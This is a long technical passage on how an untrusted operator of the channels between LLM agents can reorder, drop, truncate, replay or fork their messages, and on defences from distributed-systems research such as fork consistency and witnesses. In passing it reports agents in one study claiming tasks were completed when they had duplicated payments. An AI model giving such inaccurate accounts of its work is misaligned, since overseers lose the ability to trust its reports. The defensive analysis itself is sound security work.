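With more than four or five messages, an agent would have to use a sample of the possible orders. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) tested sampling on small models that choose from a list of options, reordering the options rather than the evidence. Accuracy fell by 10.4 points on average when they counted only the questions that a model got right in every order they tried. Averaging over two random orders reduced this loss to 7.0 points, over four to 5.0, and over eight to 3.5. Rotating the list so that each option takes each place once needs only n orders for n options, but it mostly leaves the same options next to each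 other. On one set of harder questions, rotation left a loss of 8.7 points, compared with 7.8 for eight random orders.

Liu and colleagues favour tree attention, in which the model processes each option in a separate branch, isolated from the others, and combines the branches only at the end. The order of the options then has no effect, a single call is enough, and average accuracy doesn't suffer if the model is trained this way from the start. The method might not work for messages that refer to one another, such as a vote and its withdrawal. A firm that rents its model from a provider also usually can't change how the model processes its input.

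An agent that only needs a warning that order affects its answer can get one with less computation. Paruchuri's team tested a method that compares only two answers to each question and abstains when they differ. On text questions put to Gemini models, it caught between 47% and 80% of the cases in which the answer changed across six orders.

### What an operator gains when agents wait

Both defences need every message before they can start. ChronosAttack assumes a synchronous network in which each report arrives at most ε late, so the barrier always opens eventually and this requirement is harmless. An operator that can hold a message indefinitely is more powerful than Vashagh's attacker.

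Vashagh didn't test such an operator, but the barrier's rule implies that the operator could stall the agent by withholding one message. The list would never be complete, so the agent would never ask the model for a decision. The barrier protects safety against reordering but makes liveness easier to attack. In the payment example, the operator had to withhold two votes to stall a payment that everyone supported. If the escrow firm's agent used a barrier to wait for all four votes, withholding one would be enough.

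The obvious remedy is a timeout, after which the agent decides using whatever has arrived, but the operator can hold back the messages it dislikes until the time is up, as with the firms' Friday deadline. This is arguably worse than the original problem. An agent without a barrier eventually reads all three reports, though in a bad order, whereas a timeout lets the operator keep the reliability report out of the decision altogether. Voting over all the orders of the remaining two reports doesn't recover the missing one. The wrong payment in the earlier example could also happen again if the two late messages missed the timeout.

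A longer timeout helps only if delays have a known limit, because otherwise the operator can hold messages until after it expires. The agent could also abstain when the timeout expires, as it does after a split vote. That avoids a decision on partial evidence but still lets the operator stall the agent. The right choice probably depends on the action. An agent that has missed a report can reasonably request a price quote, but it should not send $10,000 that it can't get back.

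An agent knows which tools it has queried, so it can list the reports it expects, but it can't list other agents' objections in advance because it doesn't know whether anyone will object. To use a barrier for objections, agents would have to send an explicit "no objection" when they have none, much like the signed confirmations in the payment example, and the operator could withhold these messages too.

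## Lost, incomplete and replayed messages

A barrier protects an agent from reordering only if every message eventually arrives. An operator can also drop a message permanently, deliver only part of it, or deliver an old one again. Studies from 2026 have measured how each fault affects language-model agents.

### From a network fault to a failed task

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran groups of agents more than 29,000 times and followed faults through four stages. First, a fault occurs in the network, such as a lost packet. The receiving agent may then notice a symptom, such as a late, missing or incomplete message. If it acts on that message, or waits for one that never arrives, the group's work changes. For example, a checker might accept incomplete evidence. Finally, the task succeeds or fails.

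Little can be inferred about a fault from its symptom. In 3,600 runs with faults in the network itself, 36% showed none of the tracked symptoms. A fixed delay appeared as a late message in 58.3% of cases and as a timeout in 41.7%, but lost packets and reset connections also caused timeouts. Damaged packets never led an agent to accept damaged content, presumably because the network's own error checks caught them. Those checks cannot detect when an operator shortens a message before sending it, because the shortened text is transmitted without error.

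For the main experiment, the team put faults directly into the messages between agents. The 100 tasks came from online shopping, website administration, a Reddit-style forum, software repair and office work. The faults could hit the request that tells a worker agent what to do, the observation that returns a tool's result, or the evidence handoff that passes the worker's findings on to whoever checks them or decides. The agents worked in one of three structures:

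- **Sequential:** a planner instructs a worker, the worker reports to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that decides.
- **Hierarchical:** a supervisor delegates the task to a worker, then checks the evidence and decides.
- **Flat:** the agents form the same chain as in the sequential structure, but the worker's evidence also goes straight to the agent that decides.

The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash or one of two Qwen models. Each fault was either a lost request or a message at the evidence handoff that was lost, late, incomplete, altered or outdated. Of 16,200 scheduled faults, 15,882 reached their target, and 80.2% of the runs with those faults ended in failure.

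This average depends heavily on the mix of group structures, because the sequential and hierarchical groups failed about 97% of the time and the flat groups 47%. The scoring was also strict on some tasks, where a run counted as a success only if the expected evidence had arrived, so a group could give the right answer and still fail. The 80.2% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a bad message would ruin a real business process. But the faults did cause most of the failures. When the sequential and hierarchical groups had succeeded at a task without a fault, they failed the same task at least 96.5% of the time with one.

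### Failures without an error message

The team had complete detection records for 8,335 failures. In 20.7% of them, the group carried on without any immediate sign of trouble and failed later. The share of these silent failures varied greatly with the fault:

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Incomplete evidence | 76.2% |
| Altered evidence | 26.3% |
| Old message in place of the new one | 10.0% |
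| Lost request | 2.3% |
| Evidence past its deadline | 0% |
| Lost evidence handoff | 0% |

When the final handoff disappears, the next agent has nothing to work on, so the failure is obvious. An incomplete message is harder to notice because the next agent still receives something that looks like a message. In one forum task, the verifier accepted a report that lacked three required pieces of evidence, and nothing in the workflow flagged it. An operator that wants to cause a wrong decision, not just a stall, would therefore prefer shortening messages to dropping them.

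A signature lets the recipient detect that a message has been shortened. But if the warehouse sends its damage report as three separately signed messages, the operator can drop the one about the water and the signatures on the other two will still be valid. The recipient can detect the missing message if the warehouse numbers each one in the signed text, as in "part 1 of 3". A barrier, which makes the recipient wait for all the messages before acting, also works if the recipient knows which messages to expect.

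### A second path for the evidence

A lost message does less harm if the agents can get the information again. On the website administration tasks, sequential groups running on DeepSeek succeeded 72.2% of the time after losing an observation, but never after losing the evidence handoff. The worker was still querying the website when the observation was lost, so it could query again. Of 110 such runs examined in the sequential and hierarchical structures, the worker later received another table of data in 82, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs in which it received no further table all failed. By the time of the evidence handoff, the worker had finished querying, and it did not resume in any run.

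The flat structure survives a lost handoff because the evidence has a second route. Across all the faults, flat groups succeeded in 53.0% of runs, compared with 3.3% for sequential groups and 3.2% for hierarchical groups. Almost all of this advantage came from faults at the evidence handoff. When the handoff was lost, flat groups succeeded 66.5 percentage points more often than sequential groups. The difference was less than 0.7 points when the fault affected the request or the observation, before the two routes separate.

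Changing the model helped far less. The team ran 1,408 faulted cases with every model and structure. Switching models fixed between 0.2% and 4.5% of the failures, while switching to the flat structure fixed between 19.3% and 27.0%. None of the three models was among the strongest available, so a better one might fix more, although it still couldn't use evidence it never received.

In the test that produced the 53.0% figure, the second route carried a copy of the evidence from before the fault. The figure therefore measures the benefit of an intact second path and doesn't cover an operator that controls both paths and can damage both copies. Using two topics on the same message broker adds little protection, because the operator can tamper with both with only slightly more work. The test also used faults chosen in advance. A real attacker could watch the group and choose when to interfere,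 for example by leaving the early observations alone and dropping the handoff.

Even an intact second path did little to reduce silent failures, since a spare copy of the evidence doesn't help an agent that fails to notice what is missing from the first. In runs with complete detection records, overall failures fell from 94.6% of runs in the sequential structure to 32.1% in the flat one, but silent failures fell only from 17.6% to 16.6%.

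### When resending and checking help

Zhou and colleagues also tested two kinds of protection. One resends lost messages and discards duplicates. The other checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and fetches it again if not. Of 106 failures without protection, resending and discarding duplicates fixed 67.9% and evidence checks fixed the other 32.1%, with no overlap. Resending can't repair an incomplete report, because the second copy has the same gap. In a separate test on forum tasks, evidence checks raised the success rate with incomplete messages from 44.4% to 77.8%, the same rate as without any fault.

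The team then used both protections together and corrupted a growing share of the deliveries. The table shows how many of 18 runs succeeded with and without protection.

| Corrupted deliveries | Sequential | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| First handoff only | 0 → 18 | 18 → 18 |
| First handoff and any later attempt to fetch the evidence | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
| Every path to the deciding agent | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

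The bottom row is the closest match to an operator that hosts all of a group's channels. An evidence check can still stop the agent from acting on a bad copy, but it can't produce a good one, so at best the agent stalls instead of making a wrong decision.

Independent paths need different operators. If at most f operators are dishonest and the honest ones deliver everything, f + 1 paths are enough for agents that sign their messages, because at least one path is honest and the recipient can recognise the intact copy it delivers. Without signatures, the agents need 2f + 1 paths, and the recipient accepts a message once f + 1 copies match. In the payment example, the four firms could send each vote both to the log and by email through an unrelated provider. The buyer's withdrawal would then have reached the escrow firm's agent by email at 9:25, five minutes before the wrong payment. The agent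 would have to treat an objection from either path as valid. The two providers also shouldn't depend on the same cloud company.

### What one late message costs

A message that does arrive can still cost the group more time than the operator held it back. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, measured this as amplification:

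amplification = (running time with the delay − running time without it) / length of the delay.

The team delayed one message from a planning agent to a coding agent by one second, on 30 programming tasks with five runs each. They measured amplification, which is the extra running time divided by the length of the delay, so a job that takes one second longer has an amplification of 1. The mean was 1.295 in a small demonstration with two agents. In ChatDev, the imitation software company from the earlier attack experiments, it was 59.2, so the one-second delay went with almost a minute of extra running time on average.

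The median was only 6.6, so a minority of very slow runs must have produced most of that average. The researchers attribute the high figures to effects that cascade through ChatDev's many later steps. Chance could also explain part of the effect, since language-model agents rarely do a job the same way twice, and the paper doesn't report how much the running time varied without a delay. Delaying a call to the model instead of a message gave a lower mean (48.1) but a higher median (13.9), so it is unclear which kind of delay does more harm. If the amplification is real, an operator could make a group miss a deadline with delays too short to arouse suspicion.

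### Genuine results in the wrong task

A replayed message is complete and genuine, which makes it harder to recognise than a damaged one. *TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang et al., 2026) tested what agents do when an old tool result reappears where it doesn't belong. In one case, an agent had to check attachment B and email it, but it received the genuine approval of attachment A from another task and sent attachment A instead. The old results came back through a recovery store, a message queue or a saved session, all of which an operator might use.

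The researchers distinguish four failure templates. The table applies them to the payment example and adds the check that would catch each.

| Template | In the payment example | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong task | The approval for shipment 41 arrives as the answer about shipment 42 | Task and request identifiers that don't match |
| Changed circumstances | Votes from 9:00 reappear after the warehouse has reported water damage | An expiry time that has passed, or an outdated version number |
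| Repeated effect | The approval arrives again after the payment, and the agent pays a second time | A sequence number already used, or an idempotent payment request |
| Wrong order | An approval arrives after its sender has cancelled it | A sequence number lower than the cancellation's |

No single check catches every failure in the table. An approval for the wrong shipment may be only seconds old, so an expiry time won't catch it. Making a payment request idempotent, so that repeating it has no further effect, won't help if the first payment was wrong. If the buyer's agent approves a shipment and the carrier's agent cancels it, the firms can't tell from the agents' separate sequence numbers which came first, so they need a version number for the shipment that goes up whenever its status changes.

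Without such checks, most models did badly. In the wrong-task template, eight models in three agent frameworks left a wrong final result in 64.9% of trials on average. Failure rates varied far more between models than between frameworks, from 1.9% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The other three templates were harder because the old result was about the right object. In each of them, at least 21 of the 24 combinations of model and framework failed every trial of a file-sharing task. Qwen3.8-Max never shared the wrong file in the wrong-task template but failed every time in the other three, so a model that notices a wrong name may not notice a wrong time.

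These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use. In the email case, the user's instructions let the agent act on any approved object it already saw if the check of attachment B was still in progress, so an agent that sent attachment A was partly following instructions. Each combination also had only ten trials. But the wrong action wasn't inevitable, since some models, especially Claude Opus 5, mostly avoided it in the same experiment.

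Showing the model how old a result is helped only a little. When GPT-5.5 could see age and version fields on a very old result, its error rate fell from 100% to 60%, and on less outdated results it stayed at 100%. An explicit notice that somebody had revoked the approval reduced errors to 20%. Conventional software did better. The team placed a gateway between the agent and its tools and tried three rules:

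- The gateway passes on a result only if it answers the request that the agent is currently waiting for.
- Every action needs a single-use ticket from the current session.
- Every result carries the version number of the object it describes, and the gateway rejects actions that rely on an outdated version.

Each rule prevented every wrong result in the tests and blocked no legitimate action, but the tests used only one model and one framework. A simpler rule that only compared object names caught the wrong-task replays but let the agent repeat an action it had already completed. In the payment example, the escrow firm or its bank would have to run the gateway, because the log's operator could switch the checks off.

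### Remembering old messages and letting them expire

A recipient can detect a repeated message only by keeping a record of earlier ones. In a test of the agent protocol LACP, a replayed message passed its signature check and was rejected only because the server had stored the transaction's identifier (*LLM Agent Communication Protocol (LACP) Requires Urgent Standardization* (2025)).

When agents delegate work, a record of used requests may not be enough to stop replays. Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, built a medical reimbursement system on A2A in which each request carries an authorisation from an earlier agent. An intermediary can write a new request, with a new number and a valid signature, and attach a used authorisation. Their agents therefore keep separate records of used requests and used authorisations. The system rejected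 all 100 replays of each kind. However, it keeps the records in temporary memory and loses them when it restarts, so an operator could save old messages and deliver them afterwards. The team also didn't test two copies arriving at the same moment.

Expiry times limit this risk and also keep the record from growing forever. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) contains a proof for a payment server that does two things:

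1. It remembers each payment identifier for a time TTL after accepting it.
2. It rejects any message whose timestamp differs from its own clock by more than W, where W is shorter than TTL.

The server rejects a replay that arrives within TTL because its identifier matches the stored one. It also rejects later replays, since their timestamps are more than W old. Without the stored identifiers, n replays of a payment message would unlock the purchased resource n times.

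The proof assumes the timestamp is close to when the server first accepts the message. Suppose W is five minutes, the server keeps identifiers for six, and the sender's clock is four minutes fast. A message that arrives at noon is then timestamped 12:04. The server deletes its identifier at 12:06 but would accept the timestamp until 12:09, so the operator has three minutes to replay the message. To close this gap, the server should keep identifiers for longer than 2W.

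How long a message should stay valid depends on how quickly the facts can change. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for proving that a human authorised an agent's work, sets authorisations to last 24 hours by default but recommends minutes for sensitive uses. If the votes in the payment example had expired after ten minutes, the escrow firm's agent could not have used the 9:00 votes at 9:30. But short expiry times make stalling easier, because the operator only has to hold each vote for ten minutes for it to expire.

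A fresh random number, like the one in the escrow firm's request for confirmations, can show that an answer is newer than the request without relying on clocks. This works only if the recipient checks that the number in the answer matches the one in the request. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) describes software that checks signed reports on whether a computer is in a trustworthy state. The software verified the signature but never compared the random numbers, so it accepted an old report as current.

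### Requests that are safe to repeat

When an agent gets no reply to a payment request, the request may have been lost, or the payment may have gone through and only the confirmation is missing. The agent may pay twice if it tries again, or not at all if it gives up.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment. When only the confirmation was missing, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked whether it had gone through before retrying. When the original request was still in transit, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs, because they checked before the request arrived, found nothing and sent another. When the network delivered a request twice, the action was duplicated in 74% of their runs, because they saw no error to react to.

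Better models can't fully solve the problem of late requests. Li proves that no agent can do so by checking alone if the delay has no known limit. The argument compares two situations:

1. The agent sends a payment request and hears nothing. In the first situation, the request has disappeared. In the second, it is still on its way and will take effect after a delay δ.
2. In the first situation, an agent that always completes its task has to send the request again within some time T.
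3. Completed payments take a time λ to appear in the records. If δ is longer than T + λ, the two situations look identical until the agent sends the second request, so it also does so in the second situation.
4. The original request then arrives, and the supplier receives $20,000.

Waiting before retrying works only against limited delays, and an untrusted operator chooses δ, so it can always make the delay longer than the wait. A two-minute wait gave the right result in 99% of runs when the late request always took effect after 90 seconds, but even an hour's wait achieved only 84% when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours.

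The remedy is to make the request idempotent. The agent attaches a key to the request, and the service carries out at most one request per key and answers any repeat with the original result. The agent can then resend the request until it gets a confirmation, however late the first copy arrives. When Li added key support to every service that needed it, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent left the key off its first attempt or changed it on the second. None of the 432 late requests that agents resent with the original key produced a duplicate.

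The key therefore has to stay the same on every attempt. In an experiment in *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent that restarted from a saved state after paying created a new reference number, and the bank paid again in all ten trials. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes computing the key as a hash of the agent's name, the type of action, its content and the current time period. However, an untrusted operator can hold back the confirmation until the next period begins, so that the retry gets a new key. The escrow firm's agent could instead hash only the contract, the shipment number and the word "payment", since it should never pay twice for the same shipment.

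The firm also shouldn't rely on the agent to report a double payment. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action.

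## Showing different agents different histories

Sequence numbers, expiry times and idempotent requests only protect an agent against problems in the messages it receives, and an operator can give each agent a different set. Suppose the agents of the buyer, the supplier and the escrow firm vote for release at 9:00. At 9:25 the buyer's staff find water in the crates, and the buyer's agent withdraws its vote. From then on, the operator keeps two versions of the log:

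| Time | Shown to the buyer and the carrier | Shown to the supplier and the escrow firm |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Three votes for release | Three votes for release |
| 9:25 | The buyer withdraws its vote | Nothing new |
| 9:30 | The carrier agrees to take the parts back | The escrow firm pays $10,000 |

Both versions contain only genuine, correctly signed messages, and neither has a gap in its sequence numbers. The supplier ends up with both the money and the parts. Fresh signed confirmations would have prevented this payment, but agents that constantly read a shared log can't ask for confirmation of everything they read.

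This kind of deception is called equivocation, and the operator can also cover it up. At 9:40 it could add the withdrawal after the payment in the escrow firm's version, and the payment after the withdrawal in the buyer's version. The escrow firm would think the buyer had changed its mind too late, and the buyer would think the escrow firm had ignored the withdrawal, so they would probably blame each other before suspecting the operator.

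### Signing everything seen so far

The classic remedy prevents the cover-up, though not the deception itself. It comes from research on file storage. In 2003 an attacker took over the main source-code server of Debian, a free operating system, and the administrators had to freeze development for several days while they looked for damage. With such attacks in mind, Li, Krohn and colleagues (2004), in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*, presented a file system whose users don't have to trust the server. They explain the idea with a simplified version, which would work like this for the four agents:

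1. Before every operation, including a read, the agent takes a lock so that no other agent can act at the same time. It then downloads the whole history.
2. It checks every agent's latest signature and makes sure that its own previous operation is in the history.
3. It works through the entries to find the current state, checking that each author had permission to make its change.
4. It adds its new operation, signs the entire history including that operation, sends the result to the operator and releases the lock.

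In the payment example, the buyer's agent signs a history of three votes followed by its withdrawal. The escrow firm's agent signs a history of three votes followed by its own 9:30 reading of the log. Neither history is a continuation of the other. If the operator later shows the withdrawal to the escrow firm's agent, that agent sees that the history signed with it lacks the 9:30 reading and rejects the log. The operator can't add the reading to that signed history because it doesn't have the buyer's key.

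To avoid detection, the operator must therefore keep the buyer's and carrier's agents from seeing anything the other two agents do after the split, and vice versa, for as long as the log exists. It can no longer hide a single message and then go back to showing everyone the same log. Somebody is likely to notice when the supplier's messages about the next order go unanswered.

Complete histories soon become too long to download and sign, so participants in the real SUNDR sign a summary. The summary contains a hash of the signer's current files and a version vector, a list of how many operations the signer has seen from each participant. If the entries are in the order buyer, supplier, carrier, escrow firm, the vector after the three votes is (1, 1, 0, 1). The withdrawal changes it to (2, 1, 0, 1). The escrow firm's agent, which hasn't seen the withdrawal, signs (1, 1, 0, 2) when it reads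 the log. One vector counts as earlier than another only if none of its entries is larger. Here each vector has a larger entry than the other in one position, so the two can't belong to the same history.

SUNDR assumes that each user remembers its own last operation. An agent that reloads its memory from the operator's storage after a restart might not remember it and would then accept an old version of the log, so it needs to keep its latest version number somewhere the operator can't change it. Firms that run several copies of an agent should also give each copy its own identity in the log, as Li and colleagues suggest for people who use several computers. Otherwise two honest copies could sign incompatible histories and make the operator look guilty.

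### What the theorems guarantee

Mazières and Shasha (2002), in *Building secure file systems out of Byzantine storage*, named this property fork consistency. If the server is late in showing one user even a single change by another, the two users never see each other's changes again. The histories then form a tree, with a shared trunk up to the split and a separate branch for each group of users.

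In a talk of the same title, Mazières, Li and Shasha gave a condition that is sufficient for fork consistency. A set of completed operations is fork consistent if there is a partial order < on them such that:

- < orders every two distinct operations by the same client, and
- for every operation q, the set {o | o ≤ q} is totally ordered, and every read in it reflects exactly the changes that < places before it.

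In the payment example, let o ≤ q mean that the history signed with q includes o. The operations up to the withdrawal then form one ordered list, and so do the operations up to the payment. Neither the withdrawal nor the payment comes before the other, which the condition allows. The split log is therefore fork consistent, even though it led to a wrong payment.

Cachin, shelat and Shraer (2007), in *Efficient Fork-Linearizable Access to Untrusted Shared Memory*, studied the same property under the name fork-linearizability. They model the storage as n registers, one per client. Only the owner can write to a register, but everybody can read it. In the payment example, each agent's register would hold its current vote. Let σ be the sequence of events that the clients observe. It is fork-linearizable if, for each client i, there is a subsequence σᵢ of completed operations and an arrangement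 πᵢ of σᵢ, with one operation after another, such that:

1. σᵢ contains all of client i's own completed operations.
2. πᵢ preserves real-time order, so an operation that ended before another began also comes before it in πᵢ.
3. Every read in πᵢ returns the latest value written before it.
4. If an operation appears in both πᵢ and πⱼ, the operations before it are the same in both.

The fourth condition rules out merging. Cachin and colleagues prove that their protocol guarantees fork-linearizability for n registers on a Byzantine server. If the server is correct, all operations also complete and all clients see a single history in real-time order. They calculate that with 10,000 users the protocol sends 40 kilobytes per operation, compared with 380 megabytes for SUNDR's. However, it gives up some protection against clients that collude with the server. That would be a bad trade for four firms,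 because their version vectors are tiny anyway.

Cachin and colleagues prove that no protocol can prevent the split if the clients can communicate only through the server. Their theorem states that no protocol can guarantee sequential consistency for n > 1 such registers on a Byzantine server. Sequential consistency requires only that some single order of all operations is consistent with what every client saw and keeps each client's own operations in order.

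The proof applies to the payment example. The buyer's agent writes "withdrawn" in its register and then reads the escrow firm's register, which shows no payment. The escrow firm's agent writes "paid" and then reads the buyer's register, which still contains the vote for release. If these operations happened in a single order, the buyer's read would have to come before the escrow firm's write, and the escrow firm's read before the buyer's write. Each agent also writes before it reads, so each write would have to come before the other, which is impossible. Neither agent can detect the inconsistency, because each sees only what it would have seen if the other had done nothing.

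### Why honest agents have to wait

Even when the server is correct, fork-linearizability can prevent a client's operation from completing until another client takes some steps. Cachin and colleagues prove that every protocol that guarantees fork-linearizability for n ≥ 1 registers on a potentially Byzantine server has such an execution.

The proof assumes that nobody ever has to wait and arrives at a contradiction:

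1. With an honest operator, the buyer's agent changes its register from "release" to "withdrawn", which may take several messages. The escrow firm's agent reads the register after each step.
2. The early readings return "release" and the last returns "withdrawn", so at some point the answer changes between two consecutive readings. The operator receives one message from the buyer's agent between them. The buyer's agent composed that message without knowing about the last reading of "release".
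3. A dishonest operator can therefore let the buyer's agent finish the withdrawal and only then answer the same two readings, first with its records from before that message and then with its records from after it. The escrow firm's agent reads "release" and then "withdrawn".
4. Both agents see exactly what they could have seen with an honest operator. But the agent read "release" after the withdrawal was complete and saw the withdrawal later, so the operator has split the histories and merged them again. Fork-linearizability forbids this.

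In Cachin and colleagues' protocol, a reader avoids this trap by waiting until any write in progress on the same register has finished. If the buyer's agent crashes halfway through a write, the escrow firm's agent waits forever, because it can't tell a crash from a slow network. The group then stalls even though the operator did nothing wrong. Language-model agents could lengthen the wait if they run the model in the middle of an operation. It is safer to have ordinary software complete each read or write quickly and to call the model only between operations.

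*Fork Sequential Consistency is Blocking* (Cachin, Keidar and Shraer, 2008) proves that fork sequential consistency isn't enough to remove the wait, though researchers had hoped this weaker guarantee would be. It is like fork-linearizability but preserves only the order of each client's own operations, not the real-time order between clients. With n ≥ 2 registers, any protocol that maintains fork sequential consistency even when the server is Byzantine has some execution with a correct server that either isn't sequentially consistent or isn't wait-free, meaning that every operation by a working client completes whatever the other clients do.

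### Acting first and confirming later

The same three researchers found a guarantee that does avoid waiting. Cachin, Keidar and Shraer (2011), in *Fail-Aware Untrusted Storage*, call it weak fork-linearizability. It relaxes fork-linearizability in two ways:

- In each client's view, the last operation of every client may be out of real-time order.
- After two clients' histories have split, they may still share one more operation by each client.

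It also requires any client that sees an operation to see every write that could have influenced that operation. When the server is honest, the protocol never makes one client wait for another, even if some clients crash, and each operation takes one exchange of messages with the server.

However, the weaker guarantee allows the trick from the proof. The escrow firm's agent could read "release" at 9:30, pay, and see the withdrawal only at 9:31, although the buyer's agent completed the withdrawal at 9:25. Cachin and colleagues therefore add a second layer, which gives every operation a timestamp and later sends one of two notices. A stability notice means that the client receiving it and another client have the same view of the history up to a certain operation. A failure notice means that the server has provably broken its rules. A correct server never triggers a failure notice, and every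 operation eventually becomes stable for all working clients or leads to a failure notice.

The history up to an operation that is stable for everyone must be consistent, so the outdated reading at 9:30 can never become stable for everyone. A failure notice has to follow, but it may come long after the payment. The escrow firm's agent can prepare the payment using an unconfirmed reading, but it should wait until that reading is stable for everyone before sending the money. This brings back some waiting, but only for the few irreversible actions. Stability notices also help after an attack, because the firms only need to re-examine the operations that never became stable.

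### Why a split looks like silence

Cachin and colleagues illustrate the limits of these notices with Alice and Bob in Europe and Carlos in America, who edit a shared file. After completing ten operations, Alice receives the notice [10, 8, 3], which means that her view agrees with Bob's up to her eighth operation and with Carlos's up to her third. She can't tell whether Carlos is asleep or the server is hiding his edits from her.

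An agent that communicates only through the operator is always in Alice's position. The operator can send the escrow firm's agent the same messages whether the buyer's agent has sent nothing or has sent a withdrawal that the operator is hiding. If everything the escrow firm's agent receives is identical in both cases, neither an added check nor a more capable model can tell them apart. To do that, the agent needs information that the operator can't control.

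The simplest source is a second route between the agents, such as email through an unrelated provider. *Fail-Aware Untrusted Storage* assumes a reliable connection like this between every pair of clients. The connection can be slow, and the clients don't have to be online at the same time. Before paying, the escrow firm's agent could send the others the length of its log and the latest hash, and ask for theirs. The latest hashes may differ because one agent is further ahead, but both logs must have the same hash at the shorter of the two lengths. If we ignore other reads, the fourth entry is the withdrawal in the buyer's version and the 9:30 reading in the escrow firm's. The hashes at length four differ, so the escrow firm's agent discovers the split before it pays. Without an entry for the reading, its log would look like an older copy of the buyer's, which would still be a good reason not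 to pay but wouldn't prove that the operator cheated.

Even two incompatible signed histories don't prove to an outsider that the operator was at fault, because an agent might have signed a false one. Cachin and colleagues recommend that the server also sign all its responses. Its misbehaviour then leaves evidence that the operator can't deny, and nobody can falsely accuse the operator. The firms could require these signatures in their contract with the operator.

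If the second route breaks down, the agents must either wait or act without the comparison. Li and colleagues suggest that users who consider a deliberate split serious enough can pause access during such an outage. If the firms do this, an attacker who blocks the email can delay the payment.

Li and colleagues also propose a "time stamp box", a trusted machine that updates one file through the untrusted server every five seconds. Users who all see its latest update know that the server can't have been showing them different histories for longer than that. In the payment example, the operator would have to put the box on one side of the split, and the agents on the other side would stop seeing its updates and could raise the alarm within seconds. If the box were on the escrow firm's side, the firm's agent would notice nothing, so the buyer's agent would need a way to warn it. The box lets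 agents contact one another less often, but they still need the second route.

### Witnesses and trusted hardware

Agents can also rely on independent witnesses, accepting a log only if enough of them have signed its hash. Each witness keeps the latest hash it has signed, and signs a new one only if the new log extends the old one. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, arranges its hashes in a tree so that a short proof can show that one log extends another. With four witnesses, at most one of them dishonest, three signatures are enough. Any two groups of three share at least two witnesses, so they share at least one honest witness, who won't sign both versions of a split log.

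Witnesses have a practical advantage over direct comparison. The agents don't need a second route to one another, because the operator can relay the witnesses' signatures but can't forge them. The witnesses do need to be independent of the operator, and the agents need the witnesses' genuine public keys. An operator can still withhold the signatures and stall the group. It can also present an old log with its old signatures, such as the 9:00 log with three votes for release. To prevent this, the escrow firm's agent could record that it intends to pay, then wait for the witnesses to sign a log that includes this entry. That log would also contain the earlier withdrawal.

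CATS, a storage system that Cachin and colleagues discuss, replaces the witnesses with a public bulletin board. The server regularly posts a hash of its state there, and clients check the server's answers against that hash. This works only if everyone can read the board and nobody can change old posts. Clients have nothing new to compare against until the next post.

Another approach puts a small trusted device in the operator's machine. The device assigns a number to each log entry, signs the number and entry together, and never uses a number twice. The operator can't show the withdrawal as entry 4 to one agent and the payment as entry 4 to another. A2M uses a trusted module with a log that nobody can rewrite, while TrInc needs only a counter and a signing key. The agents have to trust the manufacturer and whoever vouches for the device's key. They also have to ask the device for its latest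 entry number, with a fresh random number in the request, or the operator could show them only the first three entries and claim there is no entry 4.

According to Cachin and colleagues, a storage service based on A2M keeps all clients consistent even if the server is dishonest, which is better than detecting a split afterwards. But it provides weaker liveness than their own service when the server is honest. In one version, a client reserves a number before submitting its operation, and if it crashes in between, all the others are blocked. In the other version, a client guesses the next number and starts again if another client took it first. Some client always makes progress, but a slow one might never complete an operation. A language-model agent that rethinks its decision after every failed attempt could easily be that slow client.

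Some trusted hardware lacks such a counter. Many processors offer a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents the machine's operator can't read or change. The operator could still restart the protected program from an old saved state, or run two copies and connect different agents to each. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) therefore assumes that the protected area prevents neither attack, and has the clients check that their histories are consistent.

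## When agreement can be guaranteed

Witnesses and trusted hardware still leave one company running the log. The four firms could instead give each agent its own copy and have the agents agree on what goes into it, although someone else's network would still carry their messages. This is the problem of consensus, in which participants may start with different proposals but must all end up with the same one. Theorists have worked out fairly precisely when the participants can be sure of reaching agreement.

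### Two generals

One of the oldest results applies even to two honest participants. Two generals on opposite sides of a city can win only if they attack together, but the enemy may capture any messenger between them. The firms would face the same problem if the supplier's agent handed over the ownership papers at noon only when certain that the escrow firm's agent would pay at noon, and vice versa. The escrow firm's agent proposes noon but can't act until it knows the proposal arrived. The supplier's agent confirms but can't act until it knows the confirmation arrived, and so on.

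No number of confirmations can guarantee that both agents act if the operator can drop messages. Suppose a protocol never lets one agent act alone, and consider the run with the fewest delivered messages in which both act. If the operator drops the last of those messages and everything after it, the sender still acts, because it would have heard nothing more in either case. The recipient must then act too, so both act in a run with one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the first run having the fewest. This argument fails only if both agents act without having received anything, which they ruled out at the start.

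Borrill (2026) points out in *Circumventing the FLP Impossibility Result with Open Atomic Ethernet* that the problem becomes trivial if the network guarantees delivery within a known time. Without that guarantee, practical protocols don't require every participant to be certain at the same moment. Each participant decides once it has enough votes, and the others reach the same decision when their messages arrive.

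### The Fischer–Lynch–Paterson theorem

If every message eventually arrives and no agent ever fails, consensus is easy. Each agent sends its vote to the others, waits for every vote and applies the same rule to them. But if one agent might have crashed, the others could wait forever for its vote, so they need a way to decide without it. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that no such method always works on an asynchronous network.

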